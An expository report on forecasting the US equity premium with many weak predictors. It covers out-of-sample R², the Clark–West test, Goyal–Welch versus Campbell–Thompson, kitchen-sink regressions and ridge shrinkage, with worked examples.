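# Shrinkage and Model Averaging in Stock Return Prediction with Many Weak Predictors: The Out-of-Sample Evidence

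## The forecasting problem and how a gain is measured

The equity premium is the return of the stock market minus the return on a short-term Treasury bill over the same period. In the United States it averaged about 6% a year from 1927 to 2005, with a standard deviation of about 19% (Goyal and Welch 2007, *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*). Economists have looked for variables that predict it since at least 1920. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov 2024) re-tested 46 of them. More than a third of the 29 newer variables no longer had any statistical support even in-sample, meaning on the same data used for estimation.

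Each of these variables carries a weak signal, if any. Forecasters have two broad ways of coping with that. Shrinkage pulls estimated coefficients or forecasts towards a fixed value, usually zero or the average past premium. Forecast combination averages the forecasts of several models. Testing whether either method reliably beats a much simpler forecast requires data that the forecaster had not yet seen, and the result depends a good deal on how performance is measured.

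### The predictive regression

Nearly all of this work starts from one equation:

$$r_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t + e_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the equity premium over the next month or year, $x_t$ is a predictor whose value investors know today, and $e_{t+1}$ is everything else that moves the market. The slope $b$ is the change in the expected premium when the predictor rises by one unit. If $b$ is zero, the best forecast is a constant, and the natural estimate of that constant is the historical average, which is the mean of all equity premiums known at the time of the forecast.

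Most candidate predictors belong to a few families. One is valuation ratios, which compare share prices with what companies earn, own or pay out. The classic example is the dividend-price ratio, which is twelve months of dividends on the S&P 500 index divided by the level of the index. Value investors had long taken a high ratio as a sign that shares were cheap and future returns would be good, but academics gave the idea little weight until the 1980s (Campbell and Thompson, 2008, *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*). Another family is interest rates and the spreads between them. For example, low stock returns have tended to follow high three-month Treasury bill rates.

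Issuance variables measure how much stock companies sell, on the theory that companies sell more when prices are high. Net equity expansion, for instance, is twelve months of net new issues on the New York Stock Exchange divided by the total market value of the stocks listed there. Volatility variables are based on the idea that investors want to be compensated for bearing risk. The simplest of them, stock variance, is the sum of squared daily returns on the S&P 500.

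In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov report the t-statistic of each slope (the estimate divided by its standard error) in monthly data ending in 2020. It is 0.84 for the dividend-price ratio, −1.71 for the bill rate, −1.44 for net equity expansion and −0.18 for stock variance. All four fall short of the usual threshold for significance, which is about 2 in either direction.

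### Why the historical average is hard to beat

Low t-statistics do not prove that the true slopes are zero. They may only mean that returns are too noisy, and history too short, to measure them. The standard error of the slope in a sample of $T$ observations is roughly

$$\text{SE}(\hat b) \approx \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_x \sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the unpredictable part of the premium and $\sigma_x$ that of the predictor. Take the 79 years from 1927 to 2005, and measure the predictor in units of its own standard deviation, so that $\sigma_x = 1$. The standard error is then 19.17 divided by the square root of 79, or about 2.2 percentage points a year.

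Now suppose that a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor truly raises the expected premium by 2 points a year. That is a third of the average premium, which is large enough to matter to investors. Yet the true slope is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, and with data this noisy a researcher would need about 370 years of it to expect a t-statistic of 2. In this report, a predictor is weak if the error in estimating its coefficient is at least as large as the coefficient.

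Using monthly instead of annual data gives twelve times as many observations but does not help much. Most of these predictors move slowly, so their monthly signal shrinks along with the interval, and the expected t-statistic stays about the same. Torous and Valkanov (2000) proved in *Boundaries of Predictability* that when the signal is small enough relative to the noise, forecasts from the correct model do no better than the mean of past returns.

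The historical average also has estimation error, but the regression has to estimate a slope as well as an average level.

### A simulated real-time test

Researchers compare the two forecasts by replaying history. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, supply a convenient example with the dividend-price ratio and monthly data:

1. Take the 120 months from January 1954 to December 1963 and regress each month's premium on the previous month's dividend-price ratio.
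2. Put the ratio for December 1963 into the estimated equation. The result is the forecast for January 1964.
3. Average the premiums up to December 1963. That is the benchmark forecast for the same month.
4. Once the actual premium for January 1964 is available, record the squared error of both forecasts.
5. Add January 1964 to the sample, re-estimate everything, forecast February, and carry on until December 2004.

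This produces 492 pairs of forecasts. The scheme is called an expanding window (or a recursive scheme) because the sample grows at every step. A rolling window instead drops the oldest month whenever a new one is added, so that every estimate uses only the latest 120 months. It can follow a relation that changes over time, but its estimates are noisier. The researcher must also decide when the forecasts begin. Clark and McCracken (2011) explain in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* that a later start gives better first estimates but leaves fewer forecasts to judge, and that the literature offers little guidance on the best split.

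An out-of-sample test must use only information that investors had at the time. Statisticians publish inflation figures a month late, so Goyal and Welch wait a month before using them. Hindsight in the choice of predictors is harder to remove. Researchers found many of them by searching the same decades over which the forecasts now run, which should bias the test in the predictors' favour. For this reason, Goyal and Welch (2004), in a working-paper version of their study, conceded that theirs was not a true out-of-sample test.

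The standard score is the out-of-sample R²:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_{t+1} - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_{t+1} - \bar r_t)^2}$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the method's forecast, made at time $t$, and $\bar r_t$ is the benchmark's. A positive value means that the method had the smaller squared errors. An ordinary in-sample R² lies between 0 and 1, but this one has no lower limit, as *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) points out, since a forecast can be worse than the benchmark by any amount.

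In a made-up four-year example, the historical average stays at about 6% because a single year hardly changes a long average.

| Year | Actual premium (%) | Historical average (%) | Method's forecast (%) | Squared error, average | Squared error, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6 | 7 | 100 | 81 |
| 2 | −10 | 6 | 5 | 256 | 225 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 36 | 49 |
| Sum | | | | 396 | 371 |

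The out-of-sample R² against the historical average is 1 − 371/396, or 6.3%. The method was less accurate than the average in two of the four years, but its overall squared error was lower because its forecasts were on the right side of the average in the years when returns were furthest from it. A few extreme periods can also determine the R² in real data.

Out-of-sample R² values are very small in monthly data, and half a percent counts as good. Campbell and Thompson argue that an investor might still pay a noticeable yearly fee for forecasts with an R² that low.

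An out-of-sample R² cannot be interpreted without knowing its benchmark. Campbell and Thompson average all returns back to 1871, even for predictors whose own data start decades later, reasoning that a real investor would have had those returns. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) uses "historical average" to mean the mean of the rolling estimation window alone, which is a poor benchmark if the window is short. Even if premiums were entirely unpredictable, a fifty-year average would score an out-of-sample R² of about 7.5% against a twelve-month average. A benchmark of zero is also easier to beat, because the market has on average outperformed Treasury bills. With a mean premium of 0.5% a month and a variance of 18, roughly the values in Clark and West's simulations, a forecast equal to the true mean would score about 1.4% against zero.

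### Why a true signal can lose

In Clark and West's forecasting test, the dividend-price regression had a mean squared error of 19.14 with an expanding window, compared with 18.91 for the historical average, so its out-of-sample R² was −1.2%. When both the regression and the average used a rolling window, the R² was −3.4%.

It doesn't. Adding one predictor to the forecast brings in its signal and also the error in its estimated slope. As a rough rule, the expected out-of-sample R² against the historical average is

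$$R^2_{true} - \frac{1}{T}$$

where $R^2_{true}$ is the share of variance that the predictor would explain if one knew its slope exactly, and $T$ is the number of observations behind each estimate. Clark and West simulated monthly returns with a true signal that, by their parameters, explains about 0.17% of the variance. With 120 months of data the cost of estimation is 1/120, or 0.83%. The correct model therefore loses to the average by about 0.7%, and it needs some 48 years of data to break even.

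The rule understates the regression's forecast error. When Clark and West gave the predictor no signal and used a rolling window of 120 months, the regression's mean squared error was 0.24 higher than the benchmark's, which was 18. The rule implies a difference of 0.15. A slow-moving predictor varies little within any ten-year window, which makes its slope even harder to estimate.

Cochrane (2008), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, simulated a world in which returns are predictable because all the variation in the dividend yield comes from changes in expected returns. He then compared forecasts based on the dividend yield with forecasts based on the sample mean, starting in year 20. The dividend yield did better in only about 20% of the simulated histories. An earlier draft by Campbell and Thompson likewise found that a genuine predictor with a stable coefficient is quite likely to forecast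 poorly for an extended period.

So a negative out-of-sample R² is weak evidence against predictability, but good evidence that the forecast would have served an investor worse than the average did. These numbers support Cochrane's view that the two conclusions are compatible.

### The Clark–West test

Clark and West proposed a test that removes the handicap. Write $g_t = \hat r_t - \bar r_t$ for the gap between the method's forecast and the historical average. For each period the benchmark's squared error minus the method's is, by simple algebra,

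$$2\,(r_{t+1} - \bar r_t)\,g_t \;-\; g_t^2$$

If the predictor is useless, the first term averages out to about zero. The second is negative whenever the two forecasts differ. The useless predictor should therefore lose, and a loss of zero would already be a mild surprise in its favour. Clark and West add the squared gap back:

$$f_{t+1} = (r_{t+1} - \bar r_t)^2 - \left[(r_{t+1} - \hat r_t)^2 - (\hat r_t - \bar r_t)^2\right]$$

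The researcher averages $f$ over all forecasts and divides the average by its standard error. The researcher rejects the hypothesis of no predictability at the 10% level if the result exceeds 1.282, or at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because only a positive average is evidence for the predictor.

The correction brings the test's rejection rate much closer to its intended level. Across 48 simulated settings with useless predictors, a test meant to reject 10% of the time had a median rejection rate of 0.8% without the correction and 8% with it. The correction also improves power, though from a very low level. With a true signal, 120 months of initial data and 360 forecasts, the uncorrected test detected the signal in 3% of samples and the corrected test in 19%.

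The test's null hypothesis is that the predictor's true coefficient is zero, so a rejection is evidence that it isn't. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* shows that, in large samples, the expanding-window comparison is equivalent to one built from Wald statistics, which are standard tests of whether coefficients are zero. Clark and McCracken separate this from the question of which model forecasts better when its coefficients are estimated from a sample of the size at hand. The two questions can have different answers. In Clark and West's second example, which forecasts US economic growth with a rolling window, the larger model had a higher mean squared error than the smaller one (3.93 against 3.89), but the test still rejected in its favour with a t-statistic of 2.07.

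Applied work often omits this distinction. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) and *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) both state the Clark–West null hypothesis as an out-of-sample R² of zero or less, against the alternative that it is positive. That is harmless if R² means the value the true coefficients would give. But a reader who takes it to mean the R² in the results table will wrongly conclude that a significance star proves the forecasts were better.

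The formula shows why, since $f$ simplifies to twice the benchmark's error times the gap. It is positive on average if returns tended to come in above the historical average when the method forecast above it, and below when the method forecast below it. The test therefore measures whether the forecasts tended to differ from the historical average in the right direction, but not whether they differed by too much. Multiplying every gap by ten would make the squared errors much larger without changing the t-statistic.

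### Bias, variance and the two remedies

Shrinkage addresses the problem of how far a forecast should lean on the predictors rather than the historical average. Apart from unforecastable noise in returns, forecast error comes from bias and variance. Bias is the amount by which a method would be off on average if one could rerun history many times. Variance measures how much the forecast would change from one rerun to the next. The historical average ignores every predictor, so it is biased whenever a predictor works, but its variance is low. The predictive regression has little bias but high variance. Squared error counts both, so a forecaster can reduce it by accepting some of one to remove more of the other. Campbell and Thompson attribute their own results to this principle, under which even false restrictions on a regression help if they reduce variance by more than they add bias.

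Shrinkage does this by keeping only a fraction of the estimated signal. In Clark and West's stock example with the expanding window, the average squared gap between the two forecasts was about 0.67, and the average of $f$ works out at about 0.44. If the forecaster had used the same predictor and regression but moved only half as far from the historical average each month, the out-of-sample R² against that average would have risen from −1.2% to about +0.3%. Nobody in 1964 could have known that one half was a good fraction, and with a Clark–West t-statistic of only 1.17, the predictor's apparent signal could well be luck. Cochrane noted that Bayesian calculations already implied that investors should shrink their forecasts well back towards the sample mean, and he called the out-of-sample performance of such methods an open question.

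Forecast combination can also reduce variance, by averaging the forecasts of one-predictor models. Each model has its own estimation errors, and averaging cancels some of them to the extent that they differ across models. The forecaster also doesn't have to rely on a single model. Rapach and Zhou (2013), in *Forecasting Stock Returns*, include combination among the strategies that improve forecasts by addressing uncertainty about which predictors belong in the model and the possibility that their coefficients may change over time.

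## Single predictors and the regression that uses them all

Plain least squares is the baseline that shrinkage and forecast combination have to improve on. Goyal and Welch ran the well-known predictors through the same tests, using data up to the end of 2005. They concluded that an investor would have done just as well by assuming that the equity premium was "like it always has been".

Their annual tests cover seventeen predictors. Besides the valuation ratios, bill rate, issuance measures and stock variance already described, these include inflation, the term spread (the yield on long-term government bonds minus the bill rate) and the default yield spread (the extra yield on lower-rated corporate bonds). They also include the investment-to-capital ratio, which is business investment divided by the capital stock, and cay, which measures how far consumption departs from its usual relation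 to wealth and income. Data on dividends and earnings go back to 1872, while the other series start between 1885 and 1947.

Goyal and Welch forecast one month, one year and five years ahead. For the two longer horizons, they tried three periods. Forecasts start twenty years after a predictor's data begin in the first period and in 1965 in the second, while the third excludes all data before 1927, even from estimation.

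They also drew a graph for each predictor, which is more informative than the final score. It plots the running total

$$D_\tau = \sum_{t<\tau} \left[(r_{t+1} - \bar r_t)^2 - (r_{t+1} - \hat r_t)^2\right]$$

The line rises in years when the predictor beats the historical average and falls when it does worse. In the made-up four-year example above, its values would be 19, 50, 38 and 25. The method finishes ahead, but it gained all of its lead in the first two years. A reader who prefers a different starting date can measure the change in the line from that date.

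### The record of single predictors

Goyal and Welch said they would trust a predictor if its slope was significant in-sample, its out-of-sample record was reasonable, its line drifted generally upward, its gains did not all come from one short or unusual episode, and its line was still rising in recent decades. At the annual horizon no predictor met all of these conditions, and most met none.

The table gives Goyal and Welch's annual results for six predictors, with forecasts starting twenty years after the data begin. The out-of-sample R² compares each predictor's forecast errors with those of the historical average. Goyal and Welch adjust every R² downward for the number of coefficients, which makes little difference with one predictor.

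| Predictor | In-sample R² (%) | Out-of-sample R², all years (%) | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.49 | −2.06 | −15.14 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.08 | −1.78 | −5.98 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20 | −1.72 | −29.31 |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | 6.63 | −1.77 | −18.02 |
| Net equity expansion | 8.15 | −5.07 | −8.63 |
| Equity share of new issues | 9.15 | 2.04 | −15.33 |

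The slopes of the last four were significant in-sample, but only the equity share of new issues, the part of companies' new financing that comes from stock rather than debt, also had a significant out-of-sample result. That result depends on the oil shock of 1973–75, when the S&P 500 fell from 108 to 64 in eleven months and then recovered to 95 by the following June. Many other predictors depend on the same three years. Goyal and Welch noted that the good forecasts came in consecutive years of a very unusual period, so they hardly count as independent successes. But they also noted that nobody knows how to identify such periods in advance, and that predicting a large crash is useful. They found it clearer that no predictor had done well since then.

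Cochrane pointed out that a genuine predictor will often lose to the historical average. Goyal and Welch replied that estimation error should hurt forecasts most when samples are short, so forecasts should improve as data accumulate, but the forecasts from their predictors got worse. They also simulated histories in which the book-to-market ratio had a stable relation with returns. In the simulations where the in-sample slope was significant, as it was in the actual data, the ratio beat the historical average 78% of the time.

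A 22% chance of losing is not remarkable for one predictor, so the timing argument is stronger. It also has a weakness, because all the predictors went through the same bull market in the late 1990s, so their failures are not independent. But that boom mainly hurt the ratios that include share prices, and many of the other predictors had already stopped working sometime between the oil shock and the mid-1980s.

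Results were better at the five-year horizon. The investment-to-capital ratio had an out-of-sample R² of 12.99% against the historical average, largely because by 1997 it was forecasting a slightly negative premium for 1998–2002. The historical average implied a premium of about 31%, and the actual premium was −23%. Goyal and Welch called the ratio promising but drew no stronger conclusion, because overlapping five-year returns contain few independent observations.

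The results for cay show how much hindsight can improve a predictor's measured performance. Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson build the variable by regressing consumption on wealth and income over the full sample, so a forecast for 1975 uses coefficients that depend on data from the 1990s. With those coefficients, cay had an annual out-of-sample R² of 16.78% against the historical average. When Goyal and Welch rebuilt cay at each date using only the data available by then, the R² fell to −4.33%.

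They also tried a simple form of shrinkage. The forecast was a weighted average,

$$\lambda\, \hat r_t + (1-\lambda)\, \bar r_t$$

and at each date they chose the weight $\lambda$ that would have worked best up to then. With hindsight, some weight always beats the historical average, as moving halfway did in Clark and West's example. Weights learned in real time lost to it for almost every predictor. The errors that make a slope hard to estimate also make it hard to estimate how much of the slope to keep.

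### How badly the kitchen-sink regression did

The kitchen-sink regression uses all the predictors at once and is estimated by least squares. Its annual in-sample R² was 13.81%, higher than that of any single predictor, leaving aside cay, which uses hindsight. Its out-of-sample R² against the historical average was −139%, or −176% with forecasts starting in 1965. At a five-year horizon, the in-sample R² rose to 41% and the out-of-sample R² fell to −500%.

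With this many predictors, the deduction for coefficients makes a difference, but the regression does very badly even without it. From 1965 the regression's root mean squared error was 6.19 percentage points a year higher than the historical average's. The premium's standard deviation over those years was 15.70%, so without the deduction the out-of-sample R² would be roughly −90%, meaning that the regression's squared errors were nearly double those of the historical average.

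The main reason is arithmetic. Sixteen or so variables sounds like more information than it is. The term spread is one yield minus another, and the log dividend payout ratio is the difference between two log valuation ratios already on the list. Leaving those out, and the investment-to-capital ratio because its data start only in 1947, gives about thirteen distinct predictors. The first forecasts used twenty years of annual data. By the rough rule from the previous section, each slope costs about $1/T$ in out-of-sample R², so thirteen of them cost

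$$\frac{13}{20} = 65\%$$

and the rule understates the damage when there are nearly as many coefficients as observations. The cost falls as the sample grows, but with 78 years of data it is still 17%. The true signal would have to explain at least that much of the annual variation in returns for the regression to break even, and even its in-sample R² was lower.

Goyal and Welch found that the best fixed weight on the kitchen-sink forecast, chosen with hindsight, was negative, so a forecaster should have moved slightly in the opposite direction from it.

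Choosing among the predictors worked little better. Each year, Goyal and Welch considered every possible combination of variables and made their forecast with the combination whose past out-of-sample errors were smallest. This procedure did well until 1976 and badly afterwards, giving an out-of-sample R² of −22.5% relative to the historical average. At the five-year horizon, it was the worst method in the paper. Picking the model with the best record tends to pick the luckiest one, and the forecast changes abruptly whenever another model's record becomes the best.

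### Campbell and Thompson's reply

Some researchers responded to these results by averaging the forecasts of many one-predictor models. Campbell and Thompson kept to one predictor at a time and asked whether a sensible investor would have used the regression's forecasts. In the early 1930s, for example, share prices were very low relative to earnings, which should point to high future returns. But the slope estimated from the data available at the time was negative, so the regression forecast that stocks would do worse than Treasury bills. Campbell and Thompson thought an investor would have ignored that forecast.

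They impose two restrictions. If the estimated slope has the opposite sign to the one theory predicts, they set it to zero, and the forecast becomes the historical average. If the forecast premium is negative, they replace it with zero, on the grounds that investors would not hold a risky asset they expected to do worse than a safe one.

Both are forms of shrinkage towards zero, but they act only when the estimate is implausible. Suppose that the true slope $b$ is zero or positive. Then

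$$|\max(\hat b, 0) - b| \le |\hat b - b|$$

because replacing a negative estimate with zero always moves it closer to the truth. The same inequality holds for the forecast if the true expected premium is never negative. So if the theory is right, the restrictions cannot make the estimate worse.

The restrictions help more when the predictor is weaker. If the true slope is zero and the estimate is normally distributed, half of all estimates have the wrong sign, and the slope restriction removes half of the expected squared error. If the true slope equals its standard error, the restriction removes about a quarter. At three standard errors, the restriction hardly ever applies. Most of the benefit therefore comes from limiting the harm done by predictors with little or no signal.

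Here are some of Campbell and Thompson's results for data to the end of 2005, or 2004 for annual forecasts. All figures are out-of-sample R², in percent, measured against the historical average.

| Predictor | Monthly, unrestricted | Monthly, both restrictions | Annual, unrestricted | Annual, both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 5.63 |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio | 0.33 | 0.43 | 7.89 | 7.85 |
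| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43 | 0.00 | −3.38 | 1.39 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52 | 0.55 | 5.54 | 7.47 |
| Consumption, wealth and income | −1.36 | 0.27 | −7.75 | −1.48 |
| Default spread | −0.19 | −0.19 | −3.81 | −3.81 |

The smoothed ratio is average earnings over ten years divided by the current price. Of the twelve predictors in the monthly tests, five beat the historical average without restrictions and eight with them. The restrictions make the forecasts very slightly worse in a few cases, although Campbell and Thompson write that they never do. They help most with predictors that did badly without them, as the calculation above would suggest.

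The annual figure for the dividend-price ratio looks inconsistent with Goyal and Welch's −2.06%. Campbell and Thompson begin their forecasts in 1927, which leaves out part of the long decline after 1905 in Goyal and Welch's graph for the ratio. They also predict simple rather than log returns, use overlapping years, and do not adjust for the number of coefficients. None of these choices is unreasonable, but together they are enough to change the sign of the result.

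Campbell and Thompson then went further and stopped estimating the relation between valuation ratios and returns altogether. In a steady state, the return on stocks is the dividend yield plus the growth rate of dividends, and growth comes from the earnings that companies keep and reinvest:

$$\text{expected return} = \frac{D}{P} + \left(1 - \frac{D}{E}\right)\text{ROE}$$

where $D$, $E$ and $P$ are dividends, earnings and the share price, and ROE is the return on companies' equity. One can put today's price and average past profitability into this equation and read off a forecast. In regression terms, the intercept is fixed at zero and the slope at one. Across eleven variants of the valuation ratios, the monthly out-of-sample R² against the historical average ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% with no restrictions and from 0.24% to 0.97% with fixed coefficients. In annual data the fixed coefficients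 were sometimes worse than estimated ones, but they still beat the average in every case.

These forecasts do surprisingly well for a model that is plainly too simple. Using a wrong slope added less forecast error than estimating the slope did. But the advantage shrank over time. For the smoothed earnings-price ratio with fixed coefficients, the monthly R² fell from 1.33% in 1927–1956 to 0.51% in 1956–1980 and 0.01% in 1980–2005. The unrestricted regression had an R² of −1.06% in that last period, so the restriction was then preventing a loss rather than producing a gain.

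### Goyal and Welch on the restrictions

Goyal and Welch agreed that an investor could reasonably rule out negative forecasts, but they objected to reading much into the results. In their monthly data, the restriction applied to the dividend yield in 54% of months. A forecast that stays at zero for years contains no current information from the predictor. Many models also gave low forecasts during the 1980s and 1990s, when returns were high, so raising the negative ones to zero was bound to help.

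One predictor, the relative valuation of high-risk and low-risk stocks, beat the historical average only because the restriction overrode its forecasts for 66 months between 1957 and 1963. Goyal and Welch could not explain why those months mattered so much. Seven of eleven predictors with significant in-sample slopes still had a negative out-of-sample R² after the restrictions. The dividend-price ratio, bill rate and term spread beat the historical average over the full period but did worse than it over the last thirty years.

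The slope restriction also requires the investor to know the right sign. Theory is clear about the sign for dividends and earnings relative to prices, but much less clear for some other predictors. Campbell and Thompson's expected signs agree with the full-sample estimates, which an investor in 1930 did not have. This problem matters less than it might, because in Goyal and Welch's data the restriction rarely applied except to a few predictors that were useless anyway.

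The two papers disagree more about what to do with the numbers than about the numbers themselves. Campbell and Thompson showed that an investor could avoid the regressions' worst forecasts with almost no downside, and that the remaining forecasts were slightly better than the historical average. Goyal and Welch thought that a model needing this much correction was probably unstable and should be dropped. On the narrower question of whether shrinkage helps, Campbell and Thompson have the stronger case.

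### The 2024 re-test

Researchers proposed many more predictors after 2008, and most of these researchers knew about both papers. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* points out that the literature adopted Goyal and Welch's out-of-sample measure and Campbell and Thompson's restriction, which makes it surprising that new predictors have continued to do poorly.

Goyal and colleagues tested 29 variables from 26 papers published since 2008, alongside the original 17, on data to the end of 2021. Fewer than two thirds of the new variables were still significant in-sample, and half of those did poorly out of sample, which leaves at most nine or ten.

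Goyal and colleagues were harsher in a 2021 draft, where they wrote that a majority of the variables no longer had in-sample support. Welch and colleagues also posted a table of results online from an earlier version with data to 2020, in which only eight of the 29 new variables are significant in-sample at the 10% level. The figures below come from that table, so they differ from the published ones. Slopes give the change in the premium, in percentage points per month, quarter or year, for a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor. The out-of-sample R² is measured relative to the historical average.

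| Predictor | Horizon | t-statistic | In-sample R² (%) | Out-of-sample R² (%) | Slope, first half | Slope, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-price ratio | Month | 1.72 | 0.31 | −1.24 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Short interest | Month | −1.28 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.06 | −0.39 |
| Factor from many valuation ratios | Month | 3.44 | 3.79 | −2.21 | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | Quarter | −3.42 | 3.90 | 2.26 | −2.17 | −0.93 |
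| cay | Quarter | 0.51 | 0.17 | −11.57 | 2.64 | −0.54 |
| Consumption relative to trend | Quarter | −3.57 | 4.30 | −1.17 | −1.84 | −1.57 |
| Accruals | Year | 2.98 | 12.82 | 16.68 | 4.70 | 7.16 |
| Equity share of new issues | Year | −1.65 | 3.70 | −15.68 | −8.05 | 2.03 |

Short interest is the amount of stock that investors have borrowed and sold, hoping that prices will fall. Accruals are the part of companies' earnings not yet received in cash.

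Three of the eight slopes change sign between the two halves of the sample, and that of the earnings-price ratio almost disappears. Some of this is to be expected. Half the data makes a standard error about $\sqrt 2$ times as large, and taking the difference between two independent estimates multiplies it by $\sqrt 2$ again, so

$$\text{SE}(\hat b_1 - \hat b_2) \approx 2\,\text{SE}(\hat b)$$

where $\hat b$ is the slope from the full sample. For a predictor whose true slope equals its standard error, the two halves will show opposite signs more than a third of the time even if nothing has changed.

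By this measure, the sign change for short interest is only about one standard error, so it is not evidence of a real change. The changes for the earnings-price ratio and cay are 2.7 and 2.4 standard errors, which are harder to attribute to chance. The calculation assumes that returns were equally noisy in both halves, which is not quite right for a sample that includes the 1930s. Still, the relation with returns probably did change for some of these predictors, for reasons that researchers still debate. Expanding-window estimates adjust slowly to such a change because they still include the data from before it.

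In-sample significance is not much of a guide to forecast accuracy either. The factor that Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt proposed in 2013, which combines many valuation ratios, has a t-statistic of 3.44 but forecast less accurately than the historical average. Consumption relative to trend also did worse than the average, although its t-statistic is even larger and its slope was nearly the same in both halves of the sample. The t-statistic uses all the data, whereas a forecaster at the start of the test has only a small part of it. Short interest beat the average without being significant in-sample. Welch and colleagues advise readers to ignore such variables, since there is little reason to think the good forecasts will continue.

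The timing of the data can matter as much as the choice of predictor. Welch and colleagues tested the annual variables twice, once with a delay for publication and once as if the figures were available when the year ended. The equity share of new issues, the one variable with a significant annual out-of-sample result in 2008, had an R² of −0.32% without the delay and the −15.68% shown above with it. The R² for a related measure of companies' cash flows fell from 5.16% to −7.34% with the delay.

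Only four of the 46 variables in the online table are significant at the 10% level both in-sample and out of sample, counting annual variables with the delay. They are the bill rate (by a small margin), the investment-to-capital ratio, accruals, and the growth of consumer spending at the end of the year. Eleven variables are significant in-sample, while about five would be by luck if all 46 were useless. This is weak evidence of predictability, because researchers had picked these variables for having worked on much of the same data.

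The predictors that survive also call for some caution. Accruals have a higher R² out of sample than in-sample, which suggests that they happened to work well in the years after the forecasts began. Annual data also provide few observations. In the 2008 study, about half of the investment-to-capital ratio's annual gains came from the oil shock. Welch and colleagues warn against variables that worked only in a single year long ago.

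## Ridge and lasso when every coefficient is small

Ridge regression and lasso start from the same full list of predictors as the kitchen-sink regression, but they add a penalty that keeps the slopes small. Let $y_t$ be the equity premium measured from its average, and $b_j$ the slope on predictor $j$. Ridge chooses the slopes that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t - x_{t-1}'b)^2 + \kappa \sum_j b_j^2$$

and lasso does the same with the absolute values $|b_j|$ in place of the squares. The constant $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero the result is ordinary least squares, and at a very high value it is the historical average. In a simplified case one can work out exactly how strong the penalty should be and what it gains.

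### What least squares costs

Suppose that there are $K$ predictors, uncorrelated with each other and scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Their true slopes are $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$, and the unpredictable part of the premium has variance $\sigma^2$. A benchmark that knows the average premium and ignores the predictors has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + S$, where

$$S = \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

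is the total signal, the amount of variance that the predictors really explain.

Least squares estimates each slope from $n$ observations with a sampling variance of about $\sigma^2/n$. Because the predictors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, each slope adds exactly that much to the squared error of the forecast. The expected error is then $\sigma^2 + K\sigma^2/n$, and the gain over the benchmark is

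$$S - \frac{K\sigma^2}{n}$$

Dividing by $\sigma^2 + S$ turns this into an expected out-of-sample R² against the benchmark.

With 15 predictors, 240 monthly observations (twenty years), a noise variance of 1 and a total signal of 0.03, the estimation error of least squares is 15/240, or 0.0625, which is about twice the signal. The gain is 0.03 − 0.0625, or −0.0325, and the out-of-sample R² is −0.0325/1.03, or −3.2%. Least squares would need 500 months of data to bring the gain up to zero.

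In the example, the predictors truly explain 2.9% of the variance in monthly returns, which is generous given that an out-of-sample R² of 0.5% counts as good. But if the signal is spread evenly across the fifteen predictors, each slope is 0.045, smaller than its standard error of 0.065, so every predictor is weak.

The calculation also assumes that the slopes and the noise variance never change, that the predictors are uncorrelated within the sample, and that both forecasters know the average premium. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives a more exact formula for forecasts of held-out observations. It replaces $K/n$ with $(K+1)/(n-K-1)$, which lowers the R² in the example to −4.5%. Nearly a percentage point of that difference arises because Tipton's benchmark is an average that already includes the observation to be predicted. If the average excludes that observation, the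 R² is about −3.6%.

The loss is larger when a few observations have extreme values. In one of Tipton's examples, with ten predictors and 100 observations, skewed predictors increased the loss by about a third. Stock variance is skewed in this way because it is low most of the time and jumps in a crash.

### The best common shrinkage factor

Now multiply every estimated slope by the same factor $c$, between zero and one. This lowers the sampling variance of each slope to $c^2\sigma^2/n$ but introduces a squared bias of $(1-c)^2\beta_j^2$. Write $V = K\sigma^2/n$ for the cost of least squares. The gain over the benchmark becomes

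$$S - (1-c)^2 S - c^2 V = 2cS - c^2(S+V)$$

which is largest at

$$c^* = \frac{S}{S+V}, \qquad \text{where the gain is} \qquad \frac{S^2}{S+V}$$

In the example, $c^*$ is 0.03/0.0925, or 0.32, which means keeping about a third of each slope. This turns a clear loss into a small gain of 0.0097, and the out-of-sample R² is +0.9%.

The best shrinkage factor produces a gain whenever there is any signal. The choice also has some room for error, since every positive factor below $2c^*$ (0.65 in the example) beats the benchmark. But if the true signal were only 0.01, a forecaster who kept 32% of each slope would do slightly worse than the benchmark.

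With uncorrelated predictors, ridge regression multiplies every slope by $n/(n+\kappa)$, so the best penalty $\kappa$ is $K\sigma^2/S$, or 500 in the example. This penalty has the same effect as adding 500 months of data in which the predictors were unrelated to returns. Tipton proves that the same formula holds for correlated predictors if the true slopes are random draws centred on zero with equal variance.

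Correlated predictors change how ridge distributes the shrinkage. Suppose two valuation ratios nearly always move together. The data then contain much more information about the effect of a rise in both than about the effect of a gap between them. Ridge therefore shrinks the estimated effect of the gap much more than that of the common movement. This is one reason to prefer ridge to multiplying the kitchen-sink forecast by a constant.

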